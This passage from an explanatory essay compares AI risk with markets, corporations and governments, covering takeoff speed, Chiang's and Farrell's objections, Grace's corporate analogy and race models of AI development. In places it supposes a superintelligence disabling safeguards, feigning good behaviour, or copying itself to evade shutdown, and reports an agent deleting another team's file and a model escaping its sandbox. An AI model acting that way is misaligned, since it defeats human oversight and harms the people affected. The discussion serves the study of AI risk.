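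Ordinary people, as well as fossil fuel companies, have resisted measures to cut emissions. In 2018 the French government abandoned a planned rise in fuel tax after weeks of protests, many of them by drivers who had no other way to get to work. The European Union has had more success with a cap on emissions from power stations and heavy industry, which it introduced in 2005. Firms need a permit for each tonne they emit, and their emissions have since fallen by about half. But much of the carbon dioxide already in the air will stay there for centuries, so some of the harm would remain even if emissions stopped now.

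### Time to learn from damage

Slow harm gives people time to act, but they may spend it arguing. American regulators took almost 47 years to act on Henderson's warning about leaded petrol, and about six weeks to act on the flash crash. The crash was easier to see, but the firms' attitudes also mattered. Exchanges wanted the problem fixed because trades at a penny frightened their customers away, whereas the makers of leaded petrol would have lost a profitable product.

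If takeoff lasts ten years, people could learn from accidents with weaker systems and change the rules several times, provided they responded more like the stock exchanges than like the oil refiners. Ten years might not be enough if AI developers could keep earning money from a dangerous system while its harms remained hard to measure.

In a takeoff lasting weeks, even a response as fast as the one to the flash crash would be too slow. Only safeguards installed beforehand could help, as the pause in Chicago did. But the trading programs in Chicago weren't designed to get around the pause. A superintelligence whose goal required it to keep running would have a reason to disable such a safeguard, or to behave well until people could no longer stop it.

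### Regulators stronger than the regulated

Governments can control firms that are cleverer and faster than they are. In 2010 trading firms could submit thousands of orders a second, and SEC chair Mary Schapiro told the Senate that the agency needed better tools to keep up. The exchanges could still halt trading because the firms had no way to trade without them. AI systems similarly depend on chips and electricity. During a slow takeoff, a government that controlled these supplies could switch off a system it didn't understand, and could use other AI systems to help with inspections.

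The 2008 crisis shows how governments can lose this advantage without facing anything superhuman. Congress voluntarily gave up its authority over credit default swaps under pressure from a rich and influential industry, and regulators left other powers unused because many of them believed that markets would correct themselves. AI developers could persuade governments to do the same, and so could persuasive AI systems. In a fast takeoff, a system might copy itself to computers in other countries before officials agreed to turn off the original.

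### Decision-makers who can be punished

The threat of punishment has restrained markets less than one might hope. Prosecutors took almost five years to charge Sarao. Before 2008, many people assumed that large financial firms would avoid risks that could destroy them, but the commission found that pay often rewarded short-term gains regardless of the long-term consequences. A banker could collect a bonus in 2006 and keep it after the bank failed in 2008.

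Still, courts can't imprison a superintelligence as they can a banker, though they could punish its developers. In a slow takeoff, courts could make developers pay for small accidents, which would give them a reason to prevent larger ones. In a fast takeoff, the first serious accident might be so destructive that no court survives to hear the case. The rule that brokers must check orders before sending them is a better model for a fast takeoff, because a regulator can punish a broker who breaks it even if nothing goes wrong. The equivalent for AI would be to punish developers for skipping safety tests, as some bills now before lawmakers would allow.

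### Can institutions adapt in time?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI, to determine how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials will still take years unless people find safe ways to shorten them. Kapoor and colleagues regard institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform. They also want society to rely on many defences, of which alignment is only one, and consider resilience the most neglected. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, and argued that fields where mistakes are dangerous adopt AI decades after its invention.

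They have some evidence against a very fast takeoff. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. But the study tested the agents available in 2026, and Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly.

Slow adoption also protects people only from the systems they would have to adopt. A hospital that spends five years testing a diagnostic program protects its patients from that program's mistakes. But those patients could still be harmed by a superintelligence that someone else is running, just as people who had never heard of credit default swaps lost their jobs in 2008.

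*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that people find the comparison with ordinary technology appealing because they want it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence that the comparison is wrong. Yudkowsky's more serious objection is that people must succeed on their first try at aligning a system capable of killing everyone. People can change the rules after a failed drug trial or a stock market crash, but nobody would survive this kind of failure to do so.

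The history of stock exchanges partly supports this objection. Exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of 1987, but these did not stop the flash crash because prices fell slightly too little to trigger them. Regulators improved the rules, yet in August 2015 the prices of many funds diverged from the value of the shares they held. Regulators learned something from each failure, but they could learn this way because the exchanges always reopened the next morning.

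The usual answer is that smaller accidents would come first, especially in a slow takeoff, and that people would learn from them. Those lessons would help prevent a large accident only if the small ones resembled it. After the deaths at Bayway, for example, refiners handled concentrated lead more carefully, which made the refineries safer but didn't protect children from breathing exhaust fumes. Fixing the mistakes of today's AI agents may likewise not prevent a superintelligence's failures, if it would fail in ways that weaker systems can't.

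## Using the comparison to argue against fear of AI

The history of markets can also be a reason for calm about AI. Some writers think the fear of superintelligence is really a fear of capitalism. Others think AI is a familiar kind of thing, or that the case for AI risk must be faulty because it would also prove that corporations will destroy humanity. Some of these writers want people to worry more about companies and less about AI.

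### Fear of AI as fear of capitalism

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang published the best-known version of this argument in 2017, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI whose task is to pick strawberries. The AI keeps redesigning itself to pick more, until it destroys civilisation and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, so Chiang asks why so many technologists take it seriously. He answers that they know this behaviour from their own companies. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, for example, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings.

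His argument has roughly these premises:

1. The superintelligence that technologists fear behaves like a ruthless company. It pursues one goal, ignores the damage and accepts no outside control.
2. Nothing about superintelligence requires this. It could just as well be a kindly genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems.
3. Technologists imagine it as ruthless because they and their companies are ruthless.

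Chiang concludes that the fear tells us about capitalism and not about a real threat from AI.

He supports the second premise with the idea of "insight", the ability to recognise patterns in one's own behaviour. He found it odd that an AI could solve problems that no human can, yet never consider whether covering the planet in strawberries was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations lack insight too. The people who run them may have it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

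This comparison undermines his argument. If thousands of people with insight can form a company without it, then intelligence does not guarantee good judgement about goals. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, makes a similar point about Facebook. The company "knows" that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, because its staff know it, but it has no incentive to act on this. The strawberry-picking AI might also know exactly how people felt about its plan. It could even consider whether the plan was a good idea and conclude that it was, because it would produce more strawberries.

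Chiang is right that a superintelligence doesn't have to resemble a company. But the basic case for AI risk gives reasons to expect some resemblance, because companies want systems that persist with a task, and energy and land are useful for almost any goal. Even his mathematician might want more computers than people would give it. Readers discussing Alexander's post added that a harmless mathematician in one laboratory wouldn't stop someone else from building a dangerous system in another.

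### Where a belief comes from

Alexander's main objection is that a resemblance can't show that a danger isn't real. A fusion power plant would resemble a star in many ways, but nobody would conclude that stars are "the real fusion power plants" and that engineers will never build one. He thinks companies and superintelligent machines resemble each other because both are non-human optimisers, which would make the resemblance a reason to take the danger seriously.

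Alexander is equally suspicious of the charge of projection, in which people attribute their own faults to somebody else. He describes amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children and decide that she unconsciously hates them herself. They are then shocked to learn that the husband is abusing the children. Alexander also shows how easy it is to invent such stories. One could say that Einstein imagined stars that suck in everything around them because famous physicists drew money away from the arts, but black holes exist regardless.

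The origin of a belief can still affect how much weight to give it. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that superintelligence would be dangerous, and you then learn that many technologists fear it. If they would be three times as likely to fear it when it was dangerous as when it wasn't, your estimate should rise to 25%. If Chiang is right and they would be just as likely to fear it either way, their fear isn't evidence either way, and your estimate should stay at 10%. A successful charge of projection therefore removes some evidence for the danger without providing any against it. It also doesn't weaken the arguments of the basic case, because anyone can check those without trusting the people who first made them.

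The charge of projection also doesn't fit the facts very well. Chiang cites Facebook's old motto, "Move fast and break things", as an example of the attitude he says technologists project onto AI. But he also notes that Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, was "pretty complacent" about AI. If ruthless businesspeople project their ruthlessness onto machines, Zuckerberg should have been among the most frightened. Alexander adds that the fear of AI didn't come from Silicon Valley's billionaires. Bostrom developed his argument at Oxford, and Yudkowsky was not a businessman. Wiener's warnings predate every company that Chiang criticises.

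One reader defended Chiang by saying that his subject was capitalism. On this reading, he says that capitalism is dangerous for the same reasons that billionaires think AI is dangerous, which does not imply that AI is safe. Much of the essay supports this reading. Chiang worries about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, and he ends by asking companies to "wake up" and rethink how they practise capitalism, though not to abandon it. But he also writes that the fears about AI are probably genuine and that this "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". So he also makes a claim about AI, and his evidence for it is much weaker than his evidence about companies.

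Chiang later applied the idea to technology in general. In *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About*, Klein (2023) quotes him as saying that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism", specifically about how capitalism will use technology against people. TIME describes his related argument that, without structural changes to the economy, AI threatens to increase inequality and weaken workers. Chiang's claim about fear is plausible for many fears. A cashier about to lose her job to a machine would fear it much less if she could live comfortably without the wage. But a comfortable income wouldn't protect her from a system that nobody could switch off.

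Klein adds that there is also plenty to worry about when governments control technology. Abolishing capitalism would not get rid of badly chosen goals, since the Soviet factories that made goods too heavy to be useful had no shareholders, and a government laboratory could also build the strawberry picker.

Chiang has also made a more direct argument. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes an article in which he examined the idea of an intelligence explosion, where programs design ever better versions of themselves. The more closely he looked at its assumptions, the less plausible he found it. AI already helps to build AI, but whether or not he is right about an explosion, this is a better way to argue against the fear of AI, because it addresses what AI can do rather than the character of the people who fear it.

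### Corporations as slow AI

Charles Stross, another science fiction writer, gave a talk called *Dude, you broke the Future!* at a hackers' conference in December 2017. According to Boing Boing (2017), Stross agrees with Chiang that technology executives are projecting their fears of their own businesses onto computers. In the talk, he calls corporations "very old, very slow" AIs and dates their invention to between 1553 and 1844, when Britain began to let anyone register a company for a fee. Each corporation has an overt goal, such as brewing beer or selling insurance, but all share the implicit goal of bringing in money. A company that fails at this goes bust, or a larger one buys it. Stross finds it strange that Musk worries about an AI with a single goal while running companies designed to maximise the return to their shareholders.

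Stross also dismisses the idea of an approaching superintelligence because he thinks it resembles a religion. He expects self-improving tools that people can't understand, but he thinks they will be no more like human minds than a Boeing 737 is like a seagull. The comparison with religion has the same weakness as Chiang's charge of projection, since people can hold a true belief with religious fervour. The comparison with seagulls doesn't help much either, because a machine could outthink people without having a human mind, just as a Boeing 737 can fly much faster than a seagull without resembling one.

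But most of the talk is a warning. Stross argues that the car industry and the businesses around it kill about one and a quarter million people a year as a side effect of selling cars. Regulation made each car much safer, for example by requiring seat belts. But industries can capture their regulators, and the law can be slow. In 2011, the European Union began requiring websites to warn visitors about cookies, the small files that track them. Stross thinks this rule would have been useful in the mid-1990s, but by 2011 websites had other ways to track people. He expects regulation to work even less well against "true AIs", because they will change too fast for the law.

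Stross's comparison therefore supports the pessimist's fourth premise, that the restraints on markets would be too weak for AI, more than it supports the idea that fear of AI is absurd. It does suggest that people should worry first about less exotic systems, such as those advertisers use to hold people's attention.

### AI as a familiar kind of thing

In *Shoggoths amongst us*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) starts from a popular drawing of a chatbot as a "shoggoth", a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, hiding behind a smiling mask. Farrell accepts the picture but says that markets, bureaucracies and even democracies are shoggoths too. Each condenses more knowledge than any one person could hold. The price of copper does this, for example, as does a tax office when it sorts people's complicated lives into a few categories officials can use. Language models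 do something similar with an enormous body of text. Farrell concludes that they won't rise up and overturn us "any more (or any less)" than the older systems already have.

The economist Brad DeLong (2025) also draws this parallel in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, where he calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow-AI" systems. Farrell doesn't think any of these systems is intelligent. He thinks calling a market an artificial intelligence is the same mistake as calling a language model intelligent.

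The argument goes like this:

1. Large AI models are social technologies, like markets and bureaucracies. They organise what people know, and they have no goals of their own.
2. Markets and bureaucracies have transformed societies, but they have never turned on people in the way that a hostile agent would.
3. People should therefore expect AI to bring large changes, both good and bad, but not a takeover.

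Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues give the fullest defence of the first premise in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They describe somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a job application. The applicant is drawing on the work of thousands of earlier applicants, and of the people who rated the model's answers during training, even though the exchange looks like a conversation with a machine. Like a price or an election result, the model's answer is a summary that leaves a lot out.

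Such summaries can do damage. Farrell and colleagues point out that before 2008, central banks reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the growing instability in the housing market. They also argue that comparing AI with markets, or with printing, which helped bring about the French Revolution, should raise people's estimate of AI's possible impact.

No market or bureaucracy has ever been a hostile agent, but an ordinary bureaucracy working from false figures can still cause millions of deaths. In a 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi give an example from China under Mao. Provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain based on those figures, and over 30 million people starved to death. Humanity survived, but a person could reasonably fear a new social technology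 on the same scale.

### Systems that act on their own

The comparison with social technologies works best for a chatbot that answers a question and then waits for the next one. It works less well for an AI agent, which chooses one command after another until it finishes a task, and nobody has to read what it writes along the way. The agent in Gray Swan's test deleted another team's file, which a library catalogue can't do.

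Farrell and colleagues say that intelligent agents can perceive and act on a changing world, build and revise models of it, and design new goals. In March 2025 they judged that all AI systems were still very far from these abilities, but saw no reason in principle why a machine could not have them one day. They treated how to handle such systems as a separate debate. Their argument was about large models "at present and in the immediate future", so it was not meant to show that a superintelligence would be safe.

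Today's agents can perceive and act, at least on computers. It is less clear whether they design new goals, but the basic case for AI risk doesn't require them to. For example, the boat-racing program that circled round its targets was pursuing the score its designers had given it.

Farrell and colleagues also expected large models to find patterns that no human had noticed. Models have since done this, for example when they recently found weaknesses in cryptography. The comparison with a catalogue no longer fits a technology that makes discoveries and then acts on them, even if it learned everything from human writing. People also learn most of what they know from other people, and they still have goals.

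In the 2026 paper, Farrell and Shalizi still call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. One of their reasons is that language models are not optimisers. Developers use optimisation to train the model, but the finished model doesn't search for the best possible output. This is a fair technical point, but a guide dog doesn't calculate the best route either, and its training still enables it to get its owner to the shop. An agent that reliably brings about a certain result is a problem for people in its way, whether or not it calculates explicitly.

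Farrell and Shalizi also cite research showing that models tend to become erratic "hot messes" the longer they reason, and they doubt that larger models will easily fix this. If they are right, an agent may be too erratic to carry out a long secret plan. But agents finish many long tasks despite such lapses, and an erratic system can still cause accidents. Farrell and Shalizi also stress that statistical models do well on average but worse in rare or new situations. A takeoff would bring many situations that the training data didn't cover.

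According to *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell wrote that this way of thinking "pushes Singularity thinking to one side", the singularity being a sudden transformation by superintelligent machines. That describes the argument well. It gives people a reason to study how today's models affect offices, newspapers and elections, using the history of markets and bureaucracies. But it gives no evidence about what would happen if somebody built a system that could outthink everyone and act on its own.

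### Does fear of superintelligence distract from present harms?

Farrell and colleagues also argue that stories about superintelligent agents distract people from the problems that AI causes now. Many critics agree, pointing to harms such as biased decisions, false information and the loss of privacy. Some suspect that companies talk about extinction to avoid discussing their own products. Chiang considered whether the fear was a deliberate ploy but decided it wasn't, because Facebook had the most to gain from a distraction and its founder wasn't giving the warnings.

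Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, state the complaint as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI systems that don't exist yet. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms.

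Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for some of this. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains the growth more simply than fear of extinction does. Extra money could also pay for work on both present and future harms. Executives have signed public warnings about extinction, but so have many academics and others with nothing to sell. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI. This affiliation justifies checking the argument carefully but not rejecting it, for the same reason that Chiang's charge of projection fails.

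Distraction is still possible, because a parliament has time for only so many bills, and a minister who spends the year on superintelligence may never get round to biased hiring software. Whether this happens depends on how parliaments and newspapers behave, so it could vary by country. Some measures would help with both problems. If developers had to test their models before release and report accidents, they would probably find biased decisions as well as early signs of something worse.

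Even if the argument succeeded completely, it would show only that people talk about extinction too much. The risk could still be real, just as a patient's heart may be failing even if mentioning it distracts the surgeon repairing a broken leg.

### Does the case for AI risk prove too much?

Grace uses the comparison more carefully. She writes out the basic case for AI risk, then replaces AI systems with corporations at every step.

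| Step | AI version | Corporate version |
|---|---|---|
| Having goals | Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, because such systems are valuable | Corporations will probably pursue goals, because such corporations are valuable |
| Having bad goals | People can't specify what they want or reliably give an AI any particular goal | People can't specify what they want or reliably give a corporation any particular goal |
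| Gaining power | AI systems will take control from people, quickly or gradually, because they are far more intelligent | Corporations will take control from people, quickly or gradually, because they are far more intelligent |
| Conclusion | The future will very likely be bad | The future will very likely be bad |

Part of the second step is that a corporation that only maximises revenue may serve its owners well until it has enough influence to harm society openly. Grace admits that a couple of details, such as those about machine learning, don't carry over, but she thinks the argument can do without them. The corporate version also describes some real problems, but few people believe that corporations will wipe out humanity. If the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about corporations, it can't be enough to establish the conclusion about AI.

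Arguments of this kind show that the case for fearing AI is missing something, but not what it is missing. Suppose someone argues that tigers are dangerous because they have sharp teeth, get hungry and don't care about people. Hamsters have all of these traits too, so the argument should have mentioned size, but tigers are still dangerous.

Grace expects her opponents to say that corporations are safe for reasons that don't apply to AI. Corporations consist of people, who can rein them in, and they may not be intelligent or coherent enough to take over. She answers that the original argument must then mention these differences. This is a fair demand, because she defines superhuman AI as somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and many corporations meet that standard at a lot of tasks. But being more capable than any one person is very different from being more capable than everyone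 else together, and the original argument's step about gaining power moves from the first to the second without explanation.

### Why corporations haven't taken over

Defenders of the case for AI risk have replied that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. Even a company with two million employees employs only about one in every four thousand people on Earth. Hiring more people makes them harder to coordinate, whereas AI developers can keep building more capable systems. On this version of the argument, the danger comes after the first AI that is slightly better than the best human, if developers continue until some system, or group of systems, could overpower everyone.

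This reply supplies the missing step, but it also gives the pessimist more to prove. Grace points out that AI systems whose total ability is slightly above the mathematician John von Neumann's probably couldn't take over the world, whereas systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Nobody knows where the danger begins between these levels. The threshold also shifts because people would have AI too. A modern soldier with a machine gun could defeat a troop of Roman soldiers, but he can't conquer a modern country alone, since other soldiers have machine guns and most of them won't join him. If people could use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others, a dangerous system might need to be far more capable than one that faced people alone. The comparison with the soldier fails if the AI systems cooperate against people, or if one of them gets far ahead before the rest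 can catch up.

Grace also thinks that taking over the world is a poor plan for almost any goal, because it is so difficult. Someone who wants a good romance doesn't start by trying to control the universe, even though controlling it might help. Grace imagines superintelligent systems that try to increase Amazon's market share within broadly legal limits. In this scenario, people buy huge amounts of stuff and wonder whether it is too much, but killing everyone never looks like the systems' best strategy.

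This depends on the chance of success. Suppose a company could gain £10 billion by overthrowing a government, but would lose £1 billion if it tried and failed. With a one in a million chance of success, the attempt has an expected gain of £10,000 and an expected loss of almost £1 billion, so a company that cared only about money would obey the law. With a 99% chance, the same company with the same goal would expect to gain almost £9.9 billion by trying. So corporations behave tolerably partly because they are too weak to profit from behaving much worse, and a superintelligence might not be so weak.

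Grace's argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that bad goals and superhuman ability are enough to make disaster likely. It doesn't show that AI is no more dangerous than a corporation. To answer it, a pessimist has to explain how AI systems would gain enough power to overcome everybody else, and why people would fail to correct the systems' goals before that happened. The basic case for AI risk always included some claim of this kind, but the comparison with corporations shows how much the case depends on it.

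### Governments as the better comparison

Corporations may be a poor guide to how dangerous the most powerful organisations are. The largest governments are far more powerful, and they are one of the reasons companies behave as well as they do. No government would let an oil company keep nuclear weapons, so we can't tell from oil companies' record what they would do with such weapons.

Governments have a much worse record than corporations. Several have killed millions of their own citizens, and a few have built enough nuclear weapons to destroy most of the world's large cities. If we replaced "corporation" with "government" in Grace's argument, the conclusion would be one that many sensible people half believe, so it would no longer be obvious that the argument proved too much.

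Some of the historical record supports optimism, though. No government has ruled the whole world or lasted forever. Rival states have limited one another's power, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Optimists can hope that rival AI systems would limit one another in the same way.

But governments also depend on people who can hesitate. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a fault and told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered the satellites' sensors. The Soviet Union did not have to design Petrov's caution. A superintelligence could in principle be as cautious, but only if its developers managed to make it so.

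## How market competition affects the safety of AI development

Making a superintelligence as cautious as Petrov would take time and money, and a developer with rivals close behind may feel short of both. Markets may therefore reward companies for building dangerous AI, which could be a reason for pessimism even if a superintelligence would be nothing like a market.

### From a noisy bakery to AI

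In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, the economist James Miller argues that anyone who expects smarter-than-human AI to create a serious risk of extinction should worry about markets too. He argues this despite having written a free-market textbook and crediting markets with making most people in rich countries richer than medieval kings. He starts with a simple externality (a cost that falls on people outside a trade) and, step by step, makes it harder to deal with.

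A noisy bakery has only a few neighbours, who probably know the baker. She can offer them free bread, or those who mind the noise can move away and make room for people who don't. If the bakery pollutes the air of a whole city, she can't bargain with every resident, but the government can measure the air and set rules. If the pollution spreads around the world, governments have to agree with one another, which they are much worse at.

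Miller then supposes that the harm is slow to appear. A homeowner whose roof will fail in ten years has a reason to repair it now, even if she is selling this year, because buyers will pay less for a house with a bad roof. Politicians have no such reason to fix a problem that will appear after they leave office. Finally, he supposes that people disagree about whether the pollution is harmful, that nobody knows when it would take effect, and that politicians don't understand how it works. He thinks the danger from AI has all these features, while the profits are immediate and could run to trillions of dollars.

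This explains why the usual remedies for externalities may fail, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. If people disagree about the harm, those who deny it may be right. Agreement should also be easier to reach on AI than on most global pollution, because only a few companies build the most capable models, while cars and coal plants have many owners. If takeoff is only a few years away, the harm might arrive while today's politicians are still in office.

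Other supporters of free markets have moved in the same direction. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* discusses Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who says he opposes almost all AI regulation but has called for guardrails against catastrophic risk.

### A profitable release that could cost trillions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm worth $500 billion can gain $50 billion by releasing a new model. The release adds a 1% chance of an accident that would do $100 trillion of damage, nearly as much as the whole world produces in a year. Suppose also that the law makes the firm pay for any damage it causes.

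| | Loss if the accident happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | $500 billion | $5 billion |
| The world | $100 trillion | $1 trillion |

After an accident, a court could take at most everything the firm has. The firm's expected loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, so it still expects to gain $45 billion. The world's expected loss is 200 times as large, or $1 trillion. For the release to be worthwhile overall, customers and everyone else would have to gain at least $950 billion from it.

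On these numbers, the firm would release the model whenever the chance of an accident was below 10%. If nobody else benefited, the release would be worthwhile for the world only when the chance was below 0.05%. Higher legal damages wouldn't close the gap, because the firm already stands to lose everything. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but no insurer could pay $100 trillion.

Charging the firm before release would work better. If a regulator demanded the world's expected loss of $1 trillion in advance, the firm would keep the model to itself, and its inability to pay wouldn't weaken the deterrent. But the regulator would need to know that the chance was 1%. A developer who put it at 0.001% would calculate an expected loss of only $1 billion and call the charge absurd.

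The people who run the firm would also suffer in a catastrophe, which ought to make them more careful than the firm's financial incentives alone would. Miller thinks this may not be enough. He argues that competition could keep companies building superintelligence even if everyone involved believed they were pushing humanity towards extinction and would give up a lot of money to reduce the risk. An engineer who resigns is replaced by someone almost as good, so resigning achieves little.

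One reader objected that a chief executive has far more influence than an engineer and could redirect the firm's work. How much this would help depends on the firm's rivals. Suppose only the first such model will find buyers, and a rival is 90% likely to release an equally dangerous one if this firm holds back. Holding back then costs the firm $50 billion and lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.9%. Five chief executives who reasoned like this would all try to release first, although they might all prefer that nobody released such a model.

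Resigning may also achieve more than Miller allows. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began discussing a joint pause with rivals after resignations and public warnings from former researchers. Security failures came to light in the same period, so it is hard to say how much the resignations contributed.

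### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

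Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, so its score is 0.1. A weaker team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.3 scores 0.3 and wins. The chance of disaster is then 70%, and the stronger team's precautions make no difference.

A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the team's enmity towards that rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

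In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and all choose the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and the extra risk of disaster in that case gives it an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If this number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

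With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when there are two teams and 0.2 when there are five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI riskier.

The firm in the liability example could easily have an enmity of 1, even though that sounds extreme. If a rival's victory would make the firm's shares worthless, the firm loses $500 billion whether it is beaten or causes a catastrophe.

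Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because if it were any more careful, the second-place team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the biggest risks. Extra teams can then make the race safer if capability matters enough, because a weak team is less likely to win. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers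 the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. The model assumes a single winner, but several companies now sell competing AI systems, and being a month late doesn't ruin any of them. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. Some safety work, such as teaching an AI system to follow instructions, makes the system more useful, so companies have good commercial reasons to do it.

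### Competition that nobody wants

In his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", Scott Alexander asks why people keep up systems they all hate. He imagines a country with two rules: everybody must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everybody must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen would be better off if they all stopped at once, but anyone who stopped alone would be killed. Alexander uses Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice, as a name for whatever keeps such a system going, but stresses that nobody is in charge of it.

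Whenever competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value, those who do so win, and the rest must copy them or go out of business. A clothing manufacturer might want to pay his workers more, but he would have to raise his prices and would lose customers to cheaper rivals, who may also want to pay more. Similarly, if every AI company cut a month of safety testing, each would release its models a month earlier and none would gain on the others.

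Alexander says life isn't already much worse partly because people often have enough spare resources to give up an advantage. Physical limits also help, since exhausted workers produce less. Businesses also have to please people. A coffee plantation that sold terrible coffee would lose its buyers, and one that paid too little would lose its pickers. But this protection disappears if the owners find a pesticide that makes customers ill without their knowing why, or a robot that can pick coffee. Alexander expects technology to weaken all these restraints, which leaves coordination, such as laws and agreements, as the main hope.

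The essay gives many examples but doesn't measure how often competition gets this bad. British clothing firms have competed for more than two centuries, yet their workers earn far more than in 1850, thanks to better machines, labour laws and other employers who want to hire them. AI companies also have billions of dollars from investors, so for now they have resources to spare. Alexander ends by hoping that people will build a superintelligence that shares human values and can stop such competition, but if he is right about competition, a race is a bad way to build one.

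### Letting rivals agree to slow down

Competition law normally forbids rivals from coordinating. Adam Smith complained in 1776 that when people in the same trade meet, they end up plotting "against the public" to raise prices. Miller suggests using this tendency by letting AI firms collude. They would probably charge more and innovate less, but slower innovation might be worth having in this case. He admits that the firms could become too powerful, or even use their position to take over the world. A reader added that the agreement would be hard to keep, because the more the others slow down, the more a firm gains by secretly carrying on.

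In September 2026, a proposal similar to Miller's became the subject of a legal dispute. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to slow down together, and that the heads of the other three publicly supported him the same day. Amodei wrote that the government would need to waive competition law for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption.

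Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four AI subscribers sued. They accept that any company may slow down on its own, but argue that an agreement between companies to slow down would give subscribers less for their money. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If courts accept this reasoning, executives will have a reason to avoid discussing a slowdown at all.

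The companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley has said he would never agree to it.

Suspicion of a coordinated slowdown is reasonable, because it would let the leading companies spend less on research while keeping their customers. A narrower antitrust exemption could reduce this danger. It might allow companies to share test results and agree on when to pause, with officials present, but still forbid them from discussing prices or keeping out new competitors.

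### How AI companies have behaved under pressure

OpenAI has twice slowed down when a company in a pure race would not have. According to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, the company paused its most advanced training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. In September, it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

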